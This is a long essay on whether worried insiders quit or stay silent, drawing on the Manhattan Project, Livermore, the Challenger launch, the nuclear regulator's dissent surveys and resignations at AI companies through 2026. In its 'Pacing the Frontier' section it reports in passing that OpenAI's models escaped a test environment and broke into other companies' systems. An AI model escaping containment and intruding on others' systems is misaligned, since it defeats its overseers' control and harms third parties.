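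This is a leaver's view of the people who stayed, so it may be a little hard on them. But CERN Courier also says that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to carry on, even with Germany close to defeat. Leo Szilard's petition of July 1945 gives a rough count of objectors who stayed. In it, 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory asked President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms of surrender. Unlike Rotblat, they were objecting to a possible use of the bomb rather than to building it. Still, their number suggests that troubled scientists at the Manhattan Project stayed far more often than they left.

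In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail. The New York Review of Books qualifies the same claim with "As far as I know". The caution is sensible, because anyone who checked in 1945 why Rotblat had left would have found his cover story, that he missed his wife. Another scientist who gave a similar cover story and never wrote an essay about it would still be recorded as having left for family reasons.

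### The scientists at Livermore

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former antinuclear activist, moved to Livermore, California, in 1987 to study the people who designed nuclear weapons there. They were less alike than he had expected. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians and a surprising number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, but the scientists didn't fear the weapons they made.

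So the laboratory hadn't sorted its staff by politics, contrary to a simple reading of Schneider's theory, but the staff did agree on the question that mattered most to its work. Gusterson thought they agreed because the laboratory changed people after they arrived. In a passage of his book *Nuclear Rites* reprinted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, he writes that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" and turns them to the service of deterrence. Nuclear tests played a part in this. Young designers learned the trade by preparing them, and a successful test raised their standing.

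The same passages mention Donald King, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. He said that most employees had taken their jobs as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good, and had never thought much about the morality of it. If he was right, few people at the laboratories were alarmed to begin with, so selective exit could have had little effect. But Gusterson lived among the scientists who were there in the late 1980s, and fieldwork of that kind can't establish how many others had come to the laboratory, become frightened and left.

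Some who stayed did have doubts, mainly on a technical question. In the 1980s the laboratory insisted that it couldn't be sure old weapons would work unless it kept exploding some of them. Gusterson's essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, names one public dissenter inside the laboratory, the veteran designer Ray Kidder, who told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable without tests. Others shared their worries only in private. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that an inexperienced designer with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly confident in his own judgement.

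By then the United States had stopped testing, and the government was paying for lasers and supercomputers to replace the tests. Within about a decade the laboratory went from calling tests essential to saying it could manage without them, and Gusterson describes its staff reaching a new consensus that it could. Some of them must have changed their minds. But he also told MIT News that opinion had split by age, with older scientists still wanting real explosions and younger ones trusting simulation. As the older group retired, confidence in simulation would have risen even if nobody had been persuaded.

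### What keeps alarmed people in their jobs

Rotblat could go back to a university, and he switched from bomb work to medical physics. Many of the Livermore scientists would have found that harder. Because their work was secret, they might not have been able to show it to another employer, and Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers to American national defense". The laboratory also paid better than a university and offered well-funded research without grant applications. A security clearance similarly discourages people from leaving secret work, because it is worth a lot to employers who do such work and almost nothing to anyone else.

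Tett and Meyer distinguish three reasons people are committed to an organisation: they like it, they would lose something valuable by leaving, such as a pension, or they feel morally obliged to stay. They could analyse only the first, because too few researchers had measured the other two. This makes their analysis less useful here, since an alarmed engineer has presumably lost some of her liking for the organisation and may be staying for her pension or out of duty.

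A sense of duty can be a strong reason to stay in public service. The Cobb County Courier's *Civil servant exodus* points out that federal employees swear to "faithfully discharge the duties" of their office, and they expect to work for presidents they didn't vote for. The sociologist Jaime Kucinskas discussed the administrators she and Yvonne Zylan studied during Donald Trump's first term on a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a think tank. She said that even those alarmed by his actions mostly offered limited resistance, and that they remained highly committed to their agencies' goals.

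People with more friends at work also tend to leave less often. *How do instrumental and expressive network positions relate to turnover?*, a meta-analysis, gives a correlation of −0.48 between the number of friendships and leaving, stronger than the usual figure for job satisfaction. That figure comes from only three samples totalling 569 people, so the true one could be quite different. Hom and colleagues cite evidence that people also stay in jobs they dislike to avoid uprooting their children or interrupting a spouse's career.

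All these things keep confident staff in place too, but confident staff had less reason to leave. Their main effect on a survey is to weaken the link between what people think and whether they leave. Hom and colleagues report that attitudes predict departure more strongly when other jobs are easy to find. Selective exit should therefore be weakest at an isolated laboratory with good pensions and strongest in an industry where rivals are hiring. It may also come late, and a worried engineer who waits until her pension is safe will look like any other retiree.

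### Why famous resignations don't give a rate

To find out whether alarmed people leave more often than their colleagues, we need to know how many people were alarmed, how many of them left, and the rate at which everyone else leaves. Well-known resignations give us only a partial count of the alarmed people who left, and no information about how many were alarmed in total.

Suppose ten alarmed people resign in a year from a laboratory with 1,000 staff, and 8% of their unalarmed colleagues leave. Newspapers would report the same ten resignations whether 50 or 500 people were alarmed when the year began. If 50 were alarmed, 20% of them left, two and a half times their colleagues' rate. If 500 were alarmed, only 2% left, a quarter of their colleagues' rate, and the year's departures raised the alarmed share of the remaining staff.

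The resignations of the GE engineers in the first days of February 1976 can't settle the question, for the same reason. Minor said others shared his concerns, but a large part of the worried group left if those others numbered half a dozen, and nearly all of it stayed if they numbered several hundred.

Reporters also tend to hear about the resignations that someone wants publicized. Three engineers who hold a press conference are easier to find than a fourth who takes a job in another industry and says it was for the money. Missing people like the fourth engineer makes the estimated rate at which alarmed people leave too low. Missing alarmed people who stay and keep quiet makes it too high, because the total number of alarmed people is undercounted. We don't know which error is bigger.

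In the 1960s, the psychologist Charles Hulin measured clerical workers' job satisfaction and then recorded who quit. The same method would show whether alarmed staff leave more often than their colleagues, provided that they trusted whoever was asking. No laboratory, reactor company or AI developer seems to have published such a study of its own staff.

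## Dissenters who stay but are sidelined or silent

Even if an alarmed engineer keeps her job, outsiders may never hear her views, either because she has lost the position that made people listen to her or because she keeps her worries to herself.

A dissenter is sidelined when others take away her influence, resources or duties but keep her on the payroll. Silence is her own act, and she may keep her rank and budget. Managers can also make a sidelined dissenter's job so unpleasant that she resigns.

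| What happens | Does a survey of all staff reach her? | Does a survey of senior people or recognised experts reach her? |
|---|---|---|
| Managers move her to other work | Yes, unless it covers only her old department | Only if she keeps her rank, or her reputation in the subject |
| She loses her staff or budget | Yes | Usually at first, because her title may not change |
| Managers stop inviting her to the meetings where they decide things | Yes | Yes if the pollster goes by job title, probably not if the pollster asks managers whom to consult |
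| Managers dissolve her team, as OpenAI did with a safety team in 2024 | Yes, if she gets another job in the organisation | Perhaps not, if her standing came from the team |
| She keeps quiet | Yes, but she may not answer honestly | Yes, with the same problem |
| She resigns, or the company dismisses her | No | Only if the list includes former staff |

Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 engineers hold senior posts, and that 40% of both senior and junior engineers are worried. Managers move four of the eight worried senior engineers into junior posts and promote four unworried colleagues in their place. A survey of all 100 would still show 40% worried, but a survey of the senior engineers would show only 20%. A parliamentary committee that invites only the head of engineering is in effect surveying the senior group with a sample of one.

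### Boisjoly and McDonald at Morton Thiokol

Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company, helped inspect the boosters from a very cold launch in January 1985 and saw that a great deal of hot gas had blown past the seals. That July he sent the vice president for engineering a memo that, according to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the company didn't fix the problem.

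Boisjoly's managers did not sideline him for this. He worked on the seals with a special task force and prepared material for an August presentation to NASA headquarters. In it he judged the joint very likely to seal in the first 170 milliseconds of the rocket's ignition, moderately likely from then until 330 milliseconds, and unlikely after that. On 27 January 1986, with 18 °F (−8 °C) forecast for the night before Challenger's launch, the engineers argued against launching. Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that he worked that day to persuade engineering managers to oppose any launch below 53 °F. Senior managers overruled the engineers after a long teleconference with NASA. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

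The sidelining began after Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, the director of the booster motor project, contradicted their managers before the presidential commission on the accident. McDonald described it at a closed hearing on 2 May, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) later published. After his testimony in February, the company had put him in charge of scheduling and given his staff to someone who used to work for him. Then a new general manager made him "Director of Special Projects", still without his old staff. He said he wasn't officially demoted: "They just took my people away and gave me a more menial job". He had to borrow a colleague's copy of a presentation on the redesign, although it included a fix he had developed.

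Boisjoly, whose title was seal coordinator, told the hearing that he too was "on the sideline" in dealings with NASA. In the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*, he says that managers asked him for technical information, sometimes changed it without telling him, and had someone else present it to NASA. He later learned that the head of the company's aerospace operations had ordered his isolation. He suspected that the company wanted to be able to tell anyone who asked that he still worked there and was coordinating the redesign.

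Thiokol's managers explained the changes differently. Joseph Kilminster, the vice president who had signed the launch approval, said that he knew of no demotions, that his own assignment had changed too, and that the new general manager had reorganised the engineers. Robert Ebeling, who had managed the seal task force, said the company had dissolved it and re-formed it under somebody else. The general manager had told Ebeling that he was overworked and that the other man had nothing to do while the programme was halted. Ebeling suspected a connection with the testimony, but admitted that "at the time it seemed logical". Arnold Thompson, who had argued beside Boisjoly against the launch, kept his assignment. A reorganisation could explain why Ebeling lost his task force, but it doesn't explain well why the company kept a seal specialist away from the customer while using his work. William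 Rogers, the commission's chairman, told Kilminster that the apparent punishment of McDonald was "shocking".

The timing makes the case weaker evidence for the first premise of the survivorship argument than it seems. Boisjoly had been alarmed for a year and had said so in writing, but he kept his place in the work until he gave the commission his memos and corrected his managers' testimony. His managers punished him for exposing them, which isn't quite the same as punishing him for being worried.

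An all-staff survey in April 1986 would have reached both men. NASA would have heard much less from them, because it was getting Thiokol's view of the redesign from presentations. After senators complained, the company announced that it had restored the two men's positions, but Boisjoly calls this superficial and says that some people who had stayed silent won promotions. In July he could no longer stand the hostility and stopped work, going on extended sick leave and then, in January 1987, on long-term disability pay. Personnel records would probably have listed his departure as medical, much as Rotblat's cover story gave family reasons for his.

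### How silence comes to look like agreement

Ebeling's opinion before the accident was more drastic than anything Thiokol told NASA. He testified that he had wanted the company to stop shipping boosters until it fixed the joints. When a commissioner asked whether he had told anyone this, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Boisjoly remembered him saying it two or three times a week in seal meetings that November and December. Ebeling had not put it in writing in those words.

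Most of the engineers at the teleconference said nothing. Boisjoly writes that Jerry Mason, one of the company's most senior executives, spoke to some of them after the accident and took what they told him as support for the launch. This is Boisjoly's reading of a man he was angry with, but it shows how people counting opinions can put a silent engineer on either side.

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken named the general pattern "organisational silence". They wanted to explain how most people in an organisation could know about a problem without telling their superiors. Their explanation begins with managers who dislike criticism and believe that employees are self-interested, that managers know best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decision-making to themselves and give employees few ways to report bad news. Employees talk to one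 another about what happened to colleagues who spoke up, and come to agree that speaking up is useless or dangerous. The managers then hear no objections and assume that everyone agrees with them.

On this theory, people who aren't timid by nature can learn at work to stay silent. The theory also distinguishes people who are afraid to speak up from those who think it is futile. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017) compares two American nuclear plants that fit this distinction. Dave Lochbaum ran nuclear safety work at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. At Millstone in Connecticut, safety problems piled up in the 1990s because workers were afraid to report them. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, workers reported problems, but managers left many uncorrected for long periods. In 2002 workers there found that leaking coolant had eaten away nearly six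 inches of metal from the top of the reactor vessel. Morrison and Milliken would expect people in such a plant to stop reporting eventually, but workers at Davis-Besse apparently kept on.

Warnings can also weaken as they move up an organization, without anyone deciding to be silent. After the cold launch of January 1985, Thiokol told NASA's booster managers in a review that low temperature made gas leaks past the seals more likely. According to McDonald, the briefing to the next board up reduced this to about one line, roughly that there had been some erosion within past experience.

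### Fear of speaking up at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has unusually good data on silence among its staff, because it has surveyed them about their working climate since 1998 and has two formal procedures for dissent. Staff who review a draft document can refuse to sign it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. Anyone who disagrees with an established position can file a "differing professional opinion", which the agency must evaluate. According to the NRC's history, it created the second procedure in about 1976, apparently because people were raising technical concerns in public. A member of its staff resigned that year, at about the same time as the three GE engineers.

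Lochbaum's 2017 report collected the survey results. Between 2010 and 2015, the share of NRC staff who said they couldn't report a suspected breach of the law without fear of reprisal rose from 8% to 13%. In 2012, 18% thought that filing a differing opinion would hurt their careers. In 2013, 53% said their co-workers would not use the non-concurrence procedure. Survey consultants ask about co-workers because people tend not to admit, even in confidence, that they would keep quiet about a hazard themselves. But dozens of respondents can have the same nervous colleague in mind, so the answers can overstate how many people would keep quiet.

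Lochbaum's main complaint was that the NRC had stepped in at power plants where similar or smaller shares of workers were afraid. At San Onofre in California, about a quarter of the workers the NRC interviewed in 2010 expected managers to retaliate against anyone who took concerns to the agency. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 7% said they couldn't raise concerns without fear. The comparison is loose because the questions differed, but the NRC can't easily dismiss 13% among its own staff when it treated 7% at a plant as a warning.

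Two of the 2017 report's figures need correcting. It says that 39% of staff in 2012 did not believe they could tell their supervisors the truth without fear. Lochbaum (2015), in *Chillin’ at the NRC*, shows that this is the remainder after 61% agreed that the agency had a climate in which people could take the truth up the chain of command, so it may well include people who had no opinion. The 2017 report also says that only 15% would be willing to file a differing opinion, but the 2015 article gives 15% as the share who would *not*, with a majority willing. The 2015 version fits the rest of the data much better.

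The figures on what happened to dissenters are the most alarming, but also the least reliable because so few people seem to have responded. Among staff who had filed a non-concurrence and answered a survey in 2013, 75% felt that it had harmed their performance appraisals, 63% said that managers had excluded them from work activities, and 25% reported verbal abuse. These percentages would fit eight respondents (six, five and two of them). Among those who had filed differing opinions, 22% reported exclusion from work and 22% reported reassignment. Lochbaum (2018) calculates in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that each figure represents two people in nine. In the 2016 round, every result was either 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent.

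That second article concerns a study of reprisals that the NRC circulated internally in January 2018. Its author, Renee Pedersen, had run both dissent procedures. She reported that 68% of staff in 2015 felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and that 20% had heard of someone in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Yet the staff union and the offices that handle complaints told her of only about five reports of possible reprisal in three years. A "negative reaction" can be much milder than reprisal, and many victims may never have complained. But Morrison and Milliken's theory would also predict the gap, since a handful of cases can frighten hundreds of people who hear about them.

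An NRC spokesman told Utility Dive that the agency "strongly believes" in an environment where staff can share differing views without fear. He acknowledged that the study had found room for improvement. Managers ordered staff to carry out more than half a dozen recommendations, and a working group proposed a neutral way to investigate claims of retaliation.

In the next survey, in February 2020, 76% of the 2,802 staff responded, and scores had fallen since 2015 in all 12 categories that could be compared (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). Scores for the dissent procedures fell less than most, but under half of the answers about them were favourable. Staff remained comfortable disagreeing with their co-workers, as Ebeling had been in his seal meetings. The agency had shrunk by nearly a quarter since 2015, and the survey can't show whether the people who left were more or less content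 than those who answered.

Senior and middle managers scored at least ten points above the agency average in nearly every category, while staff who supervised nobody scored significantly below it on the dissent procedures. The survey firm called such gaps typical of large organisations. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the firm's consultant had said in an earlier briefing that the gap was wider at the NRC than at any other organisation the firm had surveyed. Contented staff may have been more likely to become managers, or becoming managers may have made them more content. Either way, asking only the agency's leaders whether staff could speak freely would have produced too favourable an answer.

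In June 2025, former commissioners, managers and staff met at a workshop held by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) to discuss how to improve the procedures. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting dozens of its regulations, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) sent a letter asking for the non-concurrences that NRC staff had filed.

### How often dissenters suffer for it

The best-known figure on retaliation comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 27 of them to light, and in ten of those cases they hid their identity. In 14 of the other 17 cases (82%), the employee lost the job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. George Galatis, an engineer at the company that owned Millstone, was one of these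 employees. His colleagues shunned him, and he said he wouldn't blow the whistle again.

The figure combines dismissal, forced exit and sidelining, so it gives no rate for sidelining alone. It also counts some people whose departure wasn't plainly retaliation. Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president, went to prison for his own part in the fraud. Carl Vogel resigned as chief executive of a telecoms company after making it disclose its problems, then found another chief executive's job within a year. Several of the employees sued for wrongful dismissal, and Dyck and colleagues couldn't tell whether they were fired for complaining or complained because they were fired.

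Ordinary complaints seem to end less badly. The 2011 National Business Ethics Survey, as summarised by the CFA Institute, found that 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing and that 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation. Among those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. In a workforce of 100, about six people would say they had experienced retaliation for reporting wrongdoing, and about seven would say they had kept quiet partly because they feared it.

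Both 82% and 22% could be right, because the public doesn't learn about dissenters at random. An engineer whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem has no reason to call a reporter. Suppose 200 engineers object to something and their managers punish 40 of them, or 20%. If 20 of the punished engineers go to court or the newspapers, and only five of the other 160 become known, then 80% of the known dissenters will have been punished.

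Dissenters also differ from their silent colleagues before anyone punishes them. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the stock analysts who exposed a fraud were already on a magazine's list of star analysts, compared with 10% of other analysts covering the same companies. A secure reputation perhaps makes it less risky to accuse a company. Money also matters. In healthcare, employees who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of what it recovers. Employees there revealed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or staff uncovered, compared with 14% in other industries, a gap that differences in honesty are unlikely to explain.

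Finally, dissenters are more likely to be remembered if they turned out to be right. Boisjoly is famous because the shuttle was lost. An engineer who had warned just as strongly about a joint that never failed would be hard to find today, however her managers had treated her. Judging dissenters by the famous ones therefore makes the group look worse treated and better at predicting disasters than it is.

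### What an anonymous survey can recover

Silence and selective exit both make a field look less worried than it is, but they need different remedies. The company that began with 40 worried engineers out of 100 had 28 worried and 54 unworried engineers left a year later. If half of the worried engineers who stayed would hide their worry when they had to sign their names, a signed survey would count 14 of the 82 engineers as worried, or 17%. An anonymous survey that the engineers trusted would count 28, or 34%. Recovering the original 40% would also require finding the 18 engineers who left, 12 of whom were worried.

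In that example, silence hides 17 percentage points of worry and departures hide 6. If staff kept leaving at the same rates for three years, silence would hide 12 points and departures 16, so promising anonymity would fix less than half of the problem.

A sidelined engineer may not need anonymity, since everyone already knows what she thinks. She needs the pollster to ask people at every level, not only those whom managers recommend. If she does want anonymity, it may be hard to protect. When the NRC released its reprisal study, it blacked out the answers of staff who had filed differing opinions, on the grounds that so few people had answered. Lochbaum thought this a bad excuse, but a survey of Thiokol that reported answers by job title would have identified its only seal coordinator.

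A confidential survey in December 1985 might have revealed Ebeling's view that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters. By 1987, a survey of the company's working engineers would have missed Boisjoly even if it was confidential, and a pollster would have had to find him through a list of former staff.

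## AI companies, where the worried have both resigned and stayed

A pollster could find many former employees of AI companies without a staff list, because they announce their resignations online and often explain why they left. But some equally alarmed colleagues have stayed, and a few have expressed their concerns publicly under their own names. So there is evidence from AI companies both for and against the claim that worried insiders leave.

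OpenAI's vice-president of research, Dario Amodei, and several colleagues left in 2020 and 2021 after disagreements about the company's direction and founded Anthropic. Most people had not yet heard of either company. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, and Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main competitors with a model called Claude.

### The departures of 2024

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned in May 2024. They had led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) reports that Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as they left.

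Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had quit in April. That August, he estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that of about 30 people who had been working there on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work, only about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated. He described people "individually giving up" and said that those who focused on AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but didn't address the count in the reply Goldman quotes.

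Kokotajlo's figures are the closest available estimate of a departure rate for alarmed staff at an AI company. They imply that 47% of OpenAI's safety researchers left within months. Nobody has suggested that nearly half of OpenAI's staff overall left in the same period, so the safety researchers probably left faster than their colleagues. But the figures are one former employee's estimate, and he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. People can also work on safety without being especially alarmed, and they might leave after their employer dissolves their team, regardless of how dangerous they think AI is.

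The losses would hardly have changed the results of a survey of the whole company. If OpenAI had 1,500 employees (an invented figure), the safety group's share of the staff would have fallen from 2% to about 1%. The departures mattered more for what the company's remaining experts could tell its managers or anyone else who asked.

Salib argued that the resignations were themselves a warning. For a researcher who feared AI, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work, so those who left must have concluded that the company had abandoned safety. He considered whether their work had become obsolete, but pointed out that Sutskever and Leike could have switched to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

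Leike's move to Anthropic, which also had advanced models to study, weakens this argument. Like Hirschman's trader with a reliable lorry, he had a better alternative. His resignation is good evidence that he thought he could do more at Anthropic, but it is weaker evidence about the danger than giving up AI research would have been.

An OpenAI researcher who stayed at the company described the departures on an internet forum. The researcher wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave largely because of it. Most of the worried people who left had "felt sidelined/unhappy", according to the researcher, and at most one had arguably lost a job for acting on such beliefs. This is one person's testimony, and colleagues don't always tell each other why they are leaving, but it agrees with the description from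 Kokotajlo, who did leave.

If they are right, alarmed people left OpenAI only after they had lost the influence that justified staying, as the theory of public evils predicts. Kokotajlo had considered leaving before November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon took him back. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, and Kokotajlo said that this "sealed the deal".

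### The price of criticism

OpenAI used to make departing employees promise not to disparage the company if they wanted to be sure of keeping shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign but kept his shares in the end, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese article about New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI told former staff that it would not enforce them.

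Such agreements don't affect a survey of current staff, which leaves out everyone who has resigned, whether or not they signed. But they make it harder for outsiders to correct the survey by looking up what former staff have said. If 20 alarmed people resign and 15 of them sign, the public hears from five and can't tell the other 15 from people who left for a better job.

The five may not be typical either. People who will risk a lot of money to speak are probably more alarmed than those who won't, unless they are just richer. So the agreements could lead outsiders to underestimate how many leavers are alarmed and overestimate how alarmed the average one is.

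In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a joint open letter about the dangers of advanced AI (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). By then, employees who had left and those who had stayed were making some of the same complaints.

### The resignations of 2026

According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI noisily within a week in February 2026. The article found that they shared ethical concerns, but the cases, as CNN described them, have little in common. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't say why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans, because users had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious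 beliefs. Two co-founders of xAI gave no clear reason for leaving, and its owner, Elon Musk, said he had reorganised the company and parted with some people.

News also emerged that week that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce pornography. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

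Of these people, only Sharma might have left out of alarm about a catastrophe, and his letter was vague. Hitzig objected to her employer's business model, so a rival that sold no advertising could have satisfied her.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September fits the survivorship claim much better. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, so his job was to make AI more capable rather than safer. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

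BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon decided to leave the industry as well as the company. According to 不懂经, he decided after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the coming year. As he remembered it, some people there no longer expected regulation or international cooperation to arrive in time. Like President Johnson's doubters, he had been allowed to object. He said you could politely tell someone at the company that you thought they were about to destroy the world, have a friendly conversation about it, and end the Zoom call.

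In October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned. He had spent three and a half years at the company and had been responsible for safety reports on 12 major model releases. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", but that this was no longer good enough. He wanted AI companies to plan slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do. OpenAI said that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage.

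The attention a resignation gets is a poor guide to how many people are leaving. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's similar post in 2024 had 6.1 million and Sharma's letter had about one million. Lichtenberg's explanation is that the public had meanwhile turned against data centres, and that people often repeat a claim because others are repeating it. Anyone who relied on the news would have thought that alarmed staff began leaving in September 2026.

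### Alarmed people who stayed

Several of Coxon's former colleagues publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as Lichtenberg reports.

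Alarm was clearly not enough to make people leave. A survey of Anthropic's staff that week would have counted Hubinger, Marks and Benton but not Coxon. If all four would have given the same answers, leaving him out would hardly have changed the results.

Their jobs may help explain the difference, because the public-evils argument for staying applies only to people who lower the risk by being there. Hubinger works on making AI safer, so he can reasonably think leaving would raise the risk. Coxon was making models more powerful. If he thought this brought the catastrophe closer, he had more reason to leave the more alarmed he became. On this reasoning, alarm should lead people who build more capable AI to leave, and safety researchers to stay as long as their companies listen to them.

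But Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, has stayed, though he has said publicly that a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities might be dangerous. He would have good reason to stay if he believed, as Coxon said people there did, that any company that overtook Anthropic would be less responsible. Coxon also told his interviewers that staying at a lab could be a way of coping with helplessness, because people who watch the next model being trained feel a little safer. Officials who overestimated their influence over the Vietnam War had much the same motive for keeping their jobs.

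Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". We would expect the opposite if turnover simply removed the worried and left the calm, although worry can rise with experience even when worried people leave faster. Marks was giving an impression rather than a measurement, and seniority isn't the same as length of service. Anthropic's most senior people include founders who left OpenAI to start a company devoted to safety, so they may have been worried from the start. Their junior colleagues joined a famous company with very valuable shares and may have had other reasons for coming.

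Even if Marks is right, company spokesmen could sound calmer than their colleagues. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but expressed fear to him in private. They would be hiding their worry from the public rather than leaving, and an anonymous survey could uncover it.

Some people have also become alarmed without leaving. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that a few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast.

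By 2026 worried researchers may also have had better reasons to stay than Kokotajlo's colleagues had in 2024. He recalled that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, agreeing with them and then doing nothing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers at the company as having much more power. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Employees said they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation, and OpenAI later supported a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

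The best researchers are scarce, and rival companies had offered a few of them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Managers listen to people who could easily leave and whom they would hate to lose, as Hirschman would have expected. But Curi notes that executives were also responding to hostile public opinion and safety incidents, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policies depended on what it saw in its own technology. So we don't know how much of the change the researchers caused. The day before the article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company's tolerance of dissent had limits.

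### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public expression of concern by AI companies' own staff is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (the use of AI to build better AI). More than 1,300 employees had signed by September, according to Nolan.

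A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list doesn't include headcounts, so it can't show what share of each company's staff signed. Anthropic's staff were more likely to sign than OpenAI's unless Anthropic had over 1.6 times as many employees. Google employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't work on building advanced AI, so dividing its signatures by its total staff would tell us very little.

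More than a thousand signatures within a day show that concern about the pace of AI was common among people who hadn't left, but not how worried the signers were. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

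Some signers left comments, which range from mild caution to dread. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Counting every signer as worried would put all four in the same category.

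Signing also didn't mean defying management, since Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some employees may have signed because their managers had. Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of those on the first day's list, withheld their names, so some of them may have feared repercussions for signing openly.

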